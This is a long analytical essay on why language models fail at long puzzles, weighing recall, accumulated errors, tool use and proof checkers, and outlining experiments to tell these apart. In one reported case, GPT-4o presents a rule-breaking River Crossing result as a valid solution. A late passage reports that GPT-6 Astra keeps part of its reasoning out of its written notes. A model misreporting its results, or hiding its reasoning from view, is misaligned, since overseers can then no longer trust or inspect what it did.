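Other recent models had not improved in the same way. On the look-alikes, Claude Opus 4.6 still reasoned as if there were a trick in 78% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 68%, compared with 37% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Language models can therefore avoid the problem, but newer or larger ones don't always do so. Looking for a trick also differs from recalling a particular solution, and may be a more general habit that riddles encourage.

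Memory also helps models with more ordinary questions. *MemoReason* (2026) gave nine models documents to reason about, with the real people and places replaced by invented ones. When this changed the correct answer, all nine models did significantly worse. On arithmetic questions, for example, six models had significant drops of 4.7% to 7.2%. When the answer stayed the same, only three of the nine did significantly worse overall. Some of the models' success with real documents therefore seems to have come from facts they already knew, but drops of this size leave most of it unexplained. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, an OpenAI model also solved an open research problem in mathematics, which it couldn't have done by recalling the answer.

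### Nine puzzles with explicit rules

Utsho and colleagues used a wider range of puzzles than Apple, and their six models also collapsed on larger puzzles. Their April 2026 set has nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. The other six are Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph coloring, cryptarithmetic (working out which digits the letters in a sum stand for), Water Jug (measuring an exact amount of water with two jugs) and Boolean satisfiability (assigning true or false to variables to meet a list of conditions).

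The researchers divided each puzzle into five or more levels of difficulty. Average accuracy fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4, but the pattern differed greatly between puzzles.

| Puzzle | How far the models got |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All solved levels 1 and 2; only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4 |
| Water Jug | All solved levels 1 to 3; only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4; none solved level 5 |
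| Boolean satisfiability | Most failed from level 3; GPT-5 Pro solved all levels up to 6 |
| Checker Jumping | Several failed from level 2; GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| River Crossing | Most failed at various points from level 2; Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did much better |
| Rubik's Cube | All solved levels 1 to 3; only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro solved level 1; nearly every other attempt failed |

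Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle strategies that don't transfer between problems. But each puzzle needs its own procedure, and a person who can solve a Rubik's Cube may be poor at Sudoku. Utsho and colleagues also don't state how many disks, pairs or checkers each level contains, so level 4 of one puzzle may be much harder than level 4 of another.

The researchers suggest that models do better on puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi because they can imitate a repetitive template. A puzzle's popularity is not enough for models to do well on it, since they did worst on Sudoku, one of the most common puzzles in the world. This still fits recall of solutions, because every Sudoku grid has its own answer and remembering one doesn't help with another. The models' success on Rubik's Cube may have a simpler explanation, because the researchers give the sequence of scrambling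 moves as the input. A model could solve the cube by undoing those moves in reverse order, without knowing anything about cubes.

They describe four patterns of failure:

- losing track of the puzzle's state, for example by moving a disk that isn't on top
- stating the rules correctly but breaking some of them, as in a Sudoku grid with repeated digits
- choosing moves that lead to an unsafe position or a dead end
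- writing longer reasoning without becoming more accurate

None of these patterns points specifically to recall, and most would also occur if a model followed a sound procedure carelessly, so the experiment shows more about where newer models fail than why. The researchers also count any reply without a complete, readable answer as a "collapse", and such replies make up nearly half of Kimi K2's results. Some wrong answers may also have passed, because the program that checks Checker Jumping answers accepts a jump over a checker of either color, although the rules allow only jumps over the opposite color.

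### What recall predicts that noisy execution does not

If a model follows the right procedure and makes random slips, its accuracy should depend mainly on the number of steps and how hard each step is. The model should do at least as well on an easier version of a puzzle, and changing the puzzle's story should make little difference. Its wrong answers should vary from one attempt to the next.

If models recall familiar solutions, we should see different errors. A model may fail an easier puzzle because it resembles a famous harder one, and its wrong answer should match the famous solution. It should also repeat the same mistake, so voting across attempts would not help, much as it fails at hard steps. Results on the unpuzzles clearly support the first two predictions. They are much weaker evidence about Apple's puzzles, which the researchers made longer but did not alter so that a familiar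 solution would be wrong.

A model can also do both. Suppose it uses a remembered solution with probability m, and otherwise works through T steps and gets each one right with probability p. If the remembered solution is correct, its overall accuracy is

m + (1 − m)p^T.

If someone has altered the puzzle so that the remembered solution is wrong, its accuracy is only

(1 − m)p^T.

The table shows the result for m = 0.25 and p = 0.99.

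| Steps | Familiar puzzle | Altered puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 74% |
| 100 | 52% | 27% |
| 500 | 25% | 0.5% |

Recall produces the gap between the two columns, which stays at 25 percentage points, while noise produces the decline down each column. A test that only makes the puzzle longer can't distinguish recall from noise. If the model has memorized solutions only up to a certain size, its accuracy on the familiar puzzle will suddenly drop by m at the next size. This could explain Claude's steep fall between seven and eight disks, but only if Claude had memorized a 127-move solution and not a 255-move one, which nobody has shown.

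Some failures may come from shortcuts rather than from recall or random slips. Malek and colleagues asked models which of four sets of true and false values made a logical formula true. With 16 variables, o1's accuracy fell from 100% to 73% and then 35% as the maximum depth of the formulas rose from 4 to 8 and then 12. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. They found that models often looked for quick ways to eliminate options, which works only on small problems, instead of following the general procedure of evaluating the whole formula.

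Familiarity could also make each move more accurate instead of supplying a whole solution. In Apple's experiments, the models must have been far less accurate per move on River Crossing than on Tower of Hanoi. If training on similar text improves accuracy per move, the length of the solution would then determine where the collapse occurs. Both Apple's explanation for the difference between the puzzles and the theory of accumulated errors would be partly right.

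## Programs, tools and machine-checked proofs

Apple's researchers made the models write out every move themselves. A model that can't list 32,767 moves without a mistake may still be able to write a short program that does. Whether this counts as solving the puzzle depends on whether the test is meant to measure the language model alone or the model with the software it can use.

### Writing a program instead of a list

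Opus and Lawsen asked models to solve the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi by writing a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. They report "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, a small fraction of what the full list of moves would take. They don't say how many attempts they made, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they could not afford enough for a strong statistical result.

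The small sample matters less than usual because the task is easy. A correct program needs only a few lines:

```
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print("Move disk " .. n .. " from " .. from .. " to " .. to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end
hanoi(15, "A", "C", "B")
```

Only the number 15 in the last line depends on the size of the puzzle, so the task is no harder with fifteen disks than with three. Success at it can't show whether a model stays reliable as puzzles grow.

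Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for these puzzles are well established and probably in the training data, so writing one is no evidence that a model can understand a problem. The objection is good if the question is whether a model could work out the method by itself, but weaker if the question is whether it has the method. Most people who know the Tower of Hanoi method learned it from a teacher or a book, and they still count as having it.

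Opus and Lawsen conclude that the models' reasoning is intact once they no longer have to list every move. Their result supports only the narrower claim that the models can state a general method. Systematic reasoning means applying a procedure, and in this test the computer that runs the Lua code does that.

### Apple's case against tools

Shojaee and colleagues allowed no tools. They explain this by comparing a model that uses tools to a student who complains about integrating by hand in a mathematics exam because software gives the answer instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the subject.

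The analogy suits River Crossing better than Tower of Hanoi. Integrating by hand requires choosing a method, so it tests understanding. Writing out 255 Tower of Hanoi moves by a known method is more like doing a very long division, and a teacher would learn little about a student's understanding from the last 200 steps.

Shojaee and colleagues also cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment to argue that a system can use tools well without understanding the problem. In it, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols, and the replies look fluent to people outside the room. But the person carries out every rule by hand, as Apple's models had to when the prompt contained the algorithm. If the thought experiment is right, flawless execution doesn't require understanding either, so a list of moves is no better a test of understanding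 than a program.

The models in Apple's experiments already had one aid, their written notes. It is still reasonable to distinguish notes from programs, because a model writes and reads its own notes, while a program executes the steps for it.

*From Proof to Program* (2025) gives some support to Apple's worry. When models had access to a code interpreter, which runs programs they write, their final scores rose by up to 19.3 percentage points. But their written reasoning became shallower, and it was less coherent the more often they used the tool. A higher score with tools is therefore not evidence of better reasoning.

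Shojaee and colleagues concede that tool use is informative when nobody knows a program for the problem and the model has to develop one.

### The "agentic gap"

Khan and colleagues at Pfizer argue that Apple measured the effect of a restrictive interface. They say the ban on code turned the models into "human simulators" that had to copy out thousands of steps. They call the difference between what a model can do with and without tools an "agentic gap".

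Their evidence comes from three ChatGPT conversations about River Crossing. In the first, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, working without tools, failed on puzzles such as moving five pairs across in a three-person boat, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". This also weakens Opus and Lawsen's suggestion that models recognized that Apple's unsolvable puzzles had no solution, because a model that calls solvable puzzles impossible may be right about an unsolvable one by accident.

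In the other two conversations, o4-mini and the standard model GPT-4o could write and run Python programs. Both solved puzzles with two to five pairs, usually with a breadth-first search, which checks every position reachable in one trip, then in two, and so on. Their three-pair puzzle had a three-person boat, which made it easier than Apple's version, where the boat held two and the models failed.

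On a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat, GPT-4o concluded that there were too many positions to search and wrote a program based on a plausible but faulty plan. It presented the result as a solution, although the result broke the rules. o4-mini also started with a faulty plan, but it simulated it, found the mistake and switched to a method that moves complete pairs. Its second solution was correct.

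Khan and colleagues describe this as success far beyond the point where accuracy collapsed in Apple's study, but 20 pairs with a four-person boat is an easy puzzle for anyone who finds the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it for 100 pairs without tools. A program could also find the solution by search, because there are only about 120 safe positions if it treats the pairs as interchangeable, compared with about two trillion positions in total if it treats every person as different.

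The conversations show that a model can use a program to find its own mistake, which is more interesting than using one to avoid writing out a long answer. But there is only one conversation per model, so they don't show how often this happens or whether o4-mini is generally better at it than GPT-4o.

### The same puzzles with Python

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, ran a larger test on all four of Apple's puzzles. They used two standard models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, and their reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Each model made five attempts at each of six sizes, from N = 3 to N = 13.

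In one condition, the model wrote a Python program and a computer ran it. In another, the model wrote the program in pseudocode and then worked through it itself. The table shows how many of five Tower of Hanoi attempts succeeded.

| Model | Method | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Lists the moves | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Works through its own pseudocode | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
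| DeepSeek-V3 | Computer runs its program | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lists the moves | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Works through its own pseudocode | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Computer runs its program | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both models could write a program that solved the puzzle at every size, but neither could reliably execute one at nine disks, so the problem in this puzzle was execution. Shojaee and colleagues ask rhetorically how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. The program here is simple, but the results show that writing it and executing it are separate abilities.

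When a computer ran the programs, the size of the puzzle stopped mattering. In each puzzle, a model's score was the same at all six sizes:

| Model | Tower of Hanoi | Blocks World | Checker Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen 3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

This would be expected if each program either contained a general method or did not. It also means that the six sizes may not be independent tests, since five programs per model could have produced the same scores. Even so, the reasoning models wrote a working Blocks World program in ten out of ten cases and the standard models in three out of ten. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and thinking seems to have helped the reasoning models find the method.

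The zero scores in Checker Jumping are puzzling because, with three checkers of each color, the board has only 140 possible arrangements, which a standard search would check almost instantly. Song and colleagues conclude that some hard reasoning tasks remain out of reach, but a fault in the test could also explain why every program failed.

Their River Crossing results are unreliable. They report that DeepSeek-R1 solved four out of five puzzles at every size up to 13 pairs and say they used Apple's boat sizes. With Apple's three-person boat, puzzles with seven or more pairs have no solution, so either the boat was larger or their checker accepted wrong answers.

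Guo and colleagues found a similar benefit from tools on their rearrangement puzzles. The twelve models they tested scored between 76% and 94% with tools and between 17% and 42% with written reasoning alone. Further training on solutions of the ideal length raised accuracy without tools by only 0.9 percentage points. They take this small gain as further evidence of a limit in the transformer's design.

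Tools don't help if they leave the difficult part to the model. In the stepwise test by Su and colleagues, a program kept track of the disks, but the model still had to choose each move. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated what it had done there about 40% of the time, even though its prompt contained the full history. So losing track of the disks can't have been the only problem.

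### How people compare

People also make mistakes on long runs of simple steps, so human error rates would be a natural standard. Khan and colleagues criticize Apple's paper, by Shojaee and colleagues, for not measuring them, but give no data on human performance either. They argue that a person asked to plan thousands of moves mentally would sensibly give up, as the models may have done.

A fair comparison between people and models must match the conditions. Someone with a real Tower of Hanoi doesn't need to remember where the disks are and can see when a large disk is about to go on a small one. Apple's test is closer to having someone dictate the moves with pencil and paper but no disks. The person would also need patience, because at one move per second, eight disks take over four minutes and fifteen take nine hours.

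Without data, we can still use the formula for accumulated errors to predict what would happen. It applies to people too, so even a careful person who made rare slips and never corrected them would show a collapse in accuracy much like the models'.

Hardly anyone would conclude that such a person lacked the procedure. Marcus accepts that many people go wrong with eight disks but argues that machines should do better. We are generous to people because they can also explain the method, continue correctly after someone points out a slip, and do better with more time or paper. The same kinds of evidence should count for a language model, although an explanation is weaker evidence if the model could have copied it from a website.

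### Mathematics in 2026

Proofs are a stronger test than puzzles in one respect, because a new proof can't be in the training data. They can also be very long, and one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. In 2026, systems built on language models solved several famous open problems.

The best-known is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859. It places all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, on a single line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. As Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge published a four-page note but no conventional paper. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

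Alpöge and Claude found the proof together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Checking the proof took both people and programs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people must check that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written programs checked the proof. The communities certified the proof as correct the next day.

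The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran another check on computers at the University of Waterloo. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, and that a second checking program found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the theorems depend. Rubinstein also began a version for human readers. Two days after the announcement, it was 265 pages long and still relied on the Lean code for thirteen of the steps it needed. The checkers had therefore accepted the proof before a complete readable account of it existed.

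An earlier result about the zeta function separates discovery from formalization more clearly, because Claude found the result before anyone formalized it. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Claude raised a lower bound in a related question about the function's zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says the result was a by-product of a request about the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined the argument, while Claude and another member of staff translated the result into Lean.

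In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that, among a set of points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Quanta Magazine describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that solved the problem "in one shot". The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

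This case is the most relevant of the three to what a model can do in a single pass. But one success doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out the problems the model failed to solve.

### What a checker contributes

A checker can make a finished proof far more reliable than the model that wrote it. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability q, and a checker rejects every wrong step so that the model can try again. Each step then takes 1/q attempts on average, so a chain of T steps takes about T/q attempts and has no errors. Without the checker, the chance of an error-free chain is q^T. The table compares the two cases for 1,000 steps.

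| Step accuracy (q) | Attempts needed with a checker | Chance of no errors without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | effectively zero |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | effectively zero |
| 0.99 | 1,010 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,001 | 37% |

If a checker tests each step and the model retries until one passes, a model that gets each step right half the time produces a chain as correct as one that is right 99.9% of the time, with only about twice as many attempts. Voting on each step fails when the model usually makes the same mistake, but a checker can still pick out the right step if the model occasionally produces it.

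For this reason, a proof that passes Lean is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on a single try. A writer would need an error rate of no more than about one file in 250,000 to have an even chance of writing all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without a mistake or any feedback. It is much more likely that Lean caught many errors along the way, but the published files can't confirm this because they contain only what passed.

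However, the proof can't be credited to Lean. Lean rejects invalid steps but not pointless ones, so a writer can produce valid steps forever without getting closer to a theorem. Su and colleagues' models also had a checker, a program that blocked every illegal move, and they still kept looping. The ideas that led to a proof after 167 years had to come from Claude and Alpöge. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tool use is informative in this kind of case, because no program for solving the problem existed.

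Some systems built on language models can therefore produce long, new and correct chains of inference. Apple's suggestion of "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" is wrong if it means that none can. Anyone who defends it would have to restrict it to models that work alone, and would still have to explain the unit distance result.

The proofs are much weaker evidence about the puzzle experiments themselves. They come from models more than a year newer than those Apple tested, so they can't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a working method for River Crossing. They also don't show that the newer models are systematic, because a systematic model would have to succeed on every instance a procedure covers, including the easy ones. GPT-5.2 failed Sato's test on a five-digit string in the same year that another OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture.

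## How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation for the collapse predicts a different result when an experimenter changes one feature of a puzzle and keeps the others the same. In the table, p is the model's step accuracy and T is the number of moves. In a corrected history, the experimenter has replaced the model's earlier moves with correct ones.

| Explanation | More moves | More choices per move | New encoding | New wording | Corrected history | Partial credit |
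|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limits or stopping early | Accuracy falls once the list is too long | No change | Shorter notation delays the fall | No change | No change | High until the list stops |
| Defective items or scoring | Falls only at sizes with faulty items | No change | Changes if the program misreads the format | Clearer instructions help | No change | Recovers with fair scoring |
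| Tokenization | Falls sooner with awkward tokens | No change | Large change | Changes only if new names split differently | No change | Errors gather at awkward symbols |
| Independent slips | Falls as p^T | No change if the model knows the method | No change | No change | No change | Falls gradually |
| Self-conditioning | Error rate rises after the first mistake | No change | No change | No change | Large improvement | Falls quickly after the first mistake |
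| Hard steps | Falls once the solution includes a hard step | May add hard steps | May remove hard steps | No change | Same error recurs | High except at a few moves |
| Recall | Drops suddenly past familiar sizes | Little change on familiar puzzles | May fall | Falls, or the old answer returns | Little help past familiar sizes | Errors match a familiar solution |

A model may have several of these problems at once. Faults in the test itself are worth checking for first, because they can distort every later result.

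The column on choices per move helps separate planning from execution. If a model's accuracy falls when more legal moves are available, the model is probably searching for a solution rather than following a method.

### Preparing the puzzles

Before testing any model, the experimenter should use a search program to confirm that every puzzle has a solution. This check would have caught Apple's impossible River Crossing puzzles. The experimenter should also test the scoring program on correct answers in several formats and on answers with deliberate mistakes, because such programs can reject correct answers and accept illegal moves.

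Scoring each part of an answer separately shows how close a failed answer came to being correct. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of logic questions in Chinese, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got just one sub-question wrong in 70% of the items it failed, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 56%.

The next step is to vary length and difficulty separately. Adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi lengthens the solution, but it also changes the number of disks in the prompt. Three variations separate these effects:

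- **More moves with the same disks.** The model always gets ten disks but writes only the first 10, 50 or 200 moves, much as in the test by Raju and Netrapalli.
- **More disks with the same number of moves.** The model gets eight disks, but the three largest are already on the goal peg. Only five disks have to move, which takes 31 moves.
- **More choices with about the same number of moves.** Eight disks on four pegs take 33 moves, about as many as five disks on three pegs, but most positions allow six legal moves instead of three. The four-peg method is also less familiar, so the experimenter should run this version with and without the method in the prompt.

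Larger puzzles are not always harder. In *BeyondBench*, an OpenAI open-weight model's accuracy on cryptarithmetic rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words give the solver more constraints.

The experimenter then makes renamed versions of the same puzzle. A test of wording should use new names that split into the same number of tokens as the old ones. A test of encoding should keep the story the same and change the labels. Names can also reveal the answer. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested models on chains of rules such as "if A then B". They found that the alphabetical labels in early versions revealed information about the order of the chain, so they switched to random labels without meaning.

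Changing only the names in a puzzle may not reveal recall, because a model can insert the new names into a memorized solution. The test set should therefore include puzzles with a small change that makes the familiar answer wrong, as in the "unpuzzles" of Malek and colleagues.

### Changing what the model writes and reads

An experimenter can vary the length of the reply on the same puzzle by asking for the whole list of moves, then about ten moves at a time, then one move at a time. Every prompt should include the current position and the previous move, so that a model that knows the alternating method can continue it from the middle.

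Multiplying the accuracies of the single moves predicts how often the whole list will be correct. Pushkin and Abbé note that earlier researchers called a shortfall from such a prediction a "compositionality gap". If there is no gap, errors on individual moves are enough to explain the collapse. If the model does much worse than predicted, something about the long reply must be lowering its accuracy. For example, earlier mistakes may lead to later ones, or the model may stop working through the steps.

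To test the effect of earlier mistakes, the experimenter gives the model the same position after three histories of equal length: its own moves, correct moves, and moves with a chosen share of errors. Comparing the correct history with no history shows the effect of length alone.

This is harder with models that write notes, because the altered answers may contradict the notes before them. Sinha and colleagues had this problem when they prompted standard models to reason step by step. They used a program to write notes that matched the altered answers, and earlier errors still lowered accuracy. When they deleted the old notes instead, the models stopped writing notes.

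### Finding where the errors fall

For each failed run, the experimenter records the first wrong move. The error rate at a given move is the number of runs that first go wrong there divided by the number that reached it without a mistake. Plotted by move, this rate is flat if errors are equally likely at every move and spikes at a hard step. Few runs may reach the later moves without a mistake, so the experimenter should also start some runs from correct positions near the end.

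The average position of the first error is a quick check on whether the error rate is constant. If the rate is constant, more runs first go wrong at early moves than at late ones, so the average among failed runs must come before the midpoint of the solution, which is move 128 for eight disks. A later average means that the error rate rises during the run.

The experimenter should also compare these rates across puzzle sizes. The seven-disk and eight-disk puzzles share their first 127 moves, so a model that uses one method for both should make those moves about equally well in each.

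Finally, the experimenter repeats each position many times and checks whether the errors recur. Suppose a model gets single moves wrong 1% of the time, and the experimenter tries each of the 255 positions in the eight-disk solution 50 times. If the errors are independent, there is only about a 4% chance that even one position will have five or more errors. A position with 30 errors out of 50 is therefore a hard step. The model's replies need to be sampled randomly so that they can differ between repeats.

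### A worked example with eight disks

Suppose a model solves 80% of seven-disk puzzles but fails all 25 attempts with eight disks, roughly as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Its replies are well below the output limit, and the scoring program has passed its checks. A constant error rate per move would predict about 64% success with eight disks, so something besides the number of moves must have changed. The table shows what different follow-up results would suggest.

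| Test | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for one move from each of the 255 positions | Errors on about 2% of moves, spread evenly | Independent slips |
| Ask for one move from each of the 255 positions | Mostly wrong at a few positions, right elsewhere | Hard steps |
| Ask for only the first 127 moves | About 80% correct | Stopping early, or trouble later in the list |
| Ask for only the first 127 moves | Still almost none correct | Recall, because the number of disks matters |
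| Put the three largest disks on the goal peg | Fails, but solves the ordinary five-disk puzzle | Recall |
| Correct the earlier moves and continue from move 100 | Many fewer errors | Self-conditioning |
| Give each disk a label that is a single token | Accuracy recovers | Tokenization |
| Accept lists in other formats | Accuracy recovers | Faulty scoring |

If the model gets 2% of single moves wrong and its errors are independent, it should solve the eight-disk puzzle only 0.6% of the time, so 25 failures are no surprise. But it should also solve only 8% of seven-disk puzzles, and it solved 80%. Independent errors can therefore explain the failure at eight disks only if the model did better at seven for some other reason, such as remembering the solution.

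If the model gets the first 127 moves right 80% of the time, the experimenter should next start it just after move 128 and ask for the remaining 127. If it also succeeds 80% of the time there, neither half contains an especially hard step, and the model should complete the whole list about 64% of the time. If it never does, the length of the requested list is the likely cause, and asking for the list in two halves should fix the failure.

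If the accuracy of the first half changes with the number of moves requested (127 or 255), the model is changing its approach in response to the length. If it changes with the number of disks in the prompt (seven or eight) while the number of moves requested stays the same, recall is more likely. Apple's experiments changed both at once, so they could not distinguish these cases.

### How many runs are enough

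If a model succeeds with probability q, the chance that it fails 25 times in a row is (1 − q)^25. The upper end of a 95% interval is about 14%, the value of q at which this chance is 2.5%.

For eight disks, a 14% success rate means a step accuracy of about 99.2%. A model that makes more than 99% of its moves correctly could therefore fail every run in an experiment like Apple's. The table shows the corresponding upper limit for other numbers of runs.

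| Runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Study that used about this number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | Islam and colleagues |
| 25 | 14% | Shojaee and colleagues |
| 50 | 7% | Pushkin and Abbé |
| 100 | 4% | *BeyondBench*, proprietary models |
| 200 | 2% | Raju and Netrapalli |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | *BeyondBench*, open models |

Small samples also make it hard to predict accuracy at one puzzle size from accuracy at another. If a model solves 20 out of 25 seven-disk puzzles, its true success rate could be from about 59% to 93%. If its error rate per move stays constant, its predicted success rate on eight disks would then be between 35% and 87%. With 160 successes in 200 seven-disk runs, the predicted range narrows to 54% to 73%.

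Larger samples need not be expensive. Raju and Netrapalli spent about $11,000 on 200,000 prompts, or five to six cents each. At that price, trying all 255 positions 50 times would cost about $700. Full solutions with long notes would cost more per run, but an experimenter needs far fewer of them.

### Benchmarks with some of these controls

*BeyondBench* is one of the largest attempts to build such controls into a test. It tests 101 models on 44 kinds of task, and it generates new problems instead of using a fixed set. Solver programs confirm that each problem has an answer, and the scoring accepts any correct one. The Tower of Hanoi puzzles use random letters for the pegs and random starting positions.

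Most open models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, who built the benchmark, conclude that current models lack the "systematic state management and backtracking mechanisms" needed for complex algorithmic reasoning. But the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi requires no backtracking, and occasional errors that accumulate over many moves would also make accuracy fall steeply.

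The benchmark excludes puzzles whose solutions would be too long for a model's output limit. For a limit of 32,000 tokens, it allows up to eight disks, whose move list takes about 3,060 tokens, not counting thinking tokens. The benchmark reserves 15% of the limit for reasoning. At eight disks, that is about 19 tokens per move, too few to write out the position each time. Models can also use the rest of the limit, and the benchmark flags replies that come close to it, so running out of room is a smaller problem than the reserve suggests.

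The benchmark also protects only partly against recall. Its estimate of more than 10^18 possible Tower of Hanoi puzzles seems too high. Using 3 to 12 disks, three different letters for the pegs and any legal starting position gives about 12 billion. That is still far too many to memorize one by one, but a remembered solution still works when only the peg letters change. Random starting positions are a better test of recall because they need different solutions.

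*BeyondBench* also reports that on seven-disk puzzles, standard models first failed at move 23 of 127 and reasoning models at move 89. If 89 were an average over many failed runs, it would rule out a constant error rate, which would put the average first failure no later than the midpoint, move 64. But the figure for standard models matches a single printed reply, so perhaps neither number is an average. The main experiments do not replace the model's history, prompt for single moves or repeat the same position, so they show where accuracy collapses but not which explanation is right.

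Islam and colleagues changed one feature at a time. They tested 16 open models on following a chain of 1 to 128 rules, ignoring up to 128 irrelevant rules, and detecting a contradiction. They excluded replies that hit the output or context limit and reported those separately. Most models stayed near 100% on chains of up to 128 rules, while models without reasoning training scored almost zero on the contradictions.

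The correct answer was "True" for every plain chain and every chain with irrelevant rules, and "Indeterminate" for every contradiction. A model that always answered "True" would score 100% on the first two tasks and zero on the third, which is close to how the models without reasoning training scored. The high scores therefore don't show that a model can follow 128 steps. Adding chains with a missing rule would fix this, because the answer would then depend on whether the chain is complete. The prompt also had no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when rules conflict, as the researchers point out.

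Each condition had only 20 trials, and for the smaller models the difficulty stopped increasing once accuracy fell below 95%. In 20 trials, a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score below 95% about a quarter of the time by chance, so some reported breaking points may come too early.

Two other benchmarks separate length from other kinds of difficulty. *CogniLoad* (2025) independently varies a logic puzzle's length, basic difficulty and share of irrelevant statements. *seqBench* (2025) also controls several sources of difficulty and reports that accuracy "collapses exponentially" beyond a depth that depends on the model. Independent slips would produce an exponential decline, so the shape of that curve is not evidence of a missing procedure.

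How researchers define a collapse also matters. Utsho and colleagues place the threshold where accuracy falls most steeply as difficulty increases, but every declining curve has such a point. A solver that uses the same method throughout the Tower of Hanoi but makes independent slips has its steepest fall where its accuracy is about 37%.

No study covers the whole procedure. Pushkin and Abbé compare long and short replies and repeat each position 50 times, but in their puzzles size and length increase together. Sinha and colleagues control the history, but mainly for running sums rather than puzzles. Raju and Netrapalli separate length from the number of disks but score only complete answers. To compare the explanations directly, someone would have to apply all these controls to the same model and puzzle.

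### What the model's notes can add

A model's notes can suggest an explanation that its answers alone would not, for example if they contain a complaint about the length of the task, a misreading of the rules or part of the solution to a different puzzle. Sinha and colleagues read the notes of Qwen3 models with thinking turned on and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. This may be why earlier mistakes no longer affected them.

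The length of the notes is less useful. In *HyperLogic*, four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote longer notes when they got the easiest questions wrong and when they got the harder ones right. Some notes contained the complete answer several times. Long notes can therefore mean productive work, confusion or repeated checking.

A model's notes may also not reflect the computation that produced its answer. A transformer computes a lot in its layers before it writes each token, and it can reach a correct answer after writing a faulty explanation. An experimenter can test whether the model uses its notes by editing them. If the notes place disk 3 on peg B and the experimenter changes this to peg C, a model that relies on them should choose its next move as if the disk were on peg C. If it makes the same move as before, it is getting the position from somewhere else.

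Some newer models may also write down less of their reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, describes reports that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that leaves part of the reasoning out of the text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional.

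The technique runs text through some of the network's layers more than once. This adds hidden computation before each token, as making the model larger would, and the model may then need fewer written steps. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that the technique does not by itself stop the model from writing out steps.

In puzzle experiments, therefore, a step missing from the notes is weak evidence that the model skipped it. Tests based on the moves still work, because they do not depend on what the model records in its notes.

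Doing reasoning steps without writing them down could also affect accuracy. Raju and Netrapalli argue that writing a token corrects small internal errors, because the network must output a single symbol and can then continue from it. A model that does more steps between tokens would lose some of this correction. Comparing the same model's accuracy with and without written notes, on both single moves and longer runs, would show whether this loss matters.

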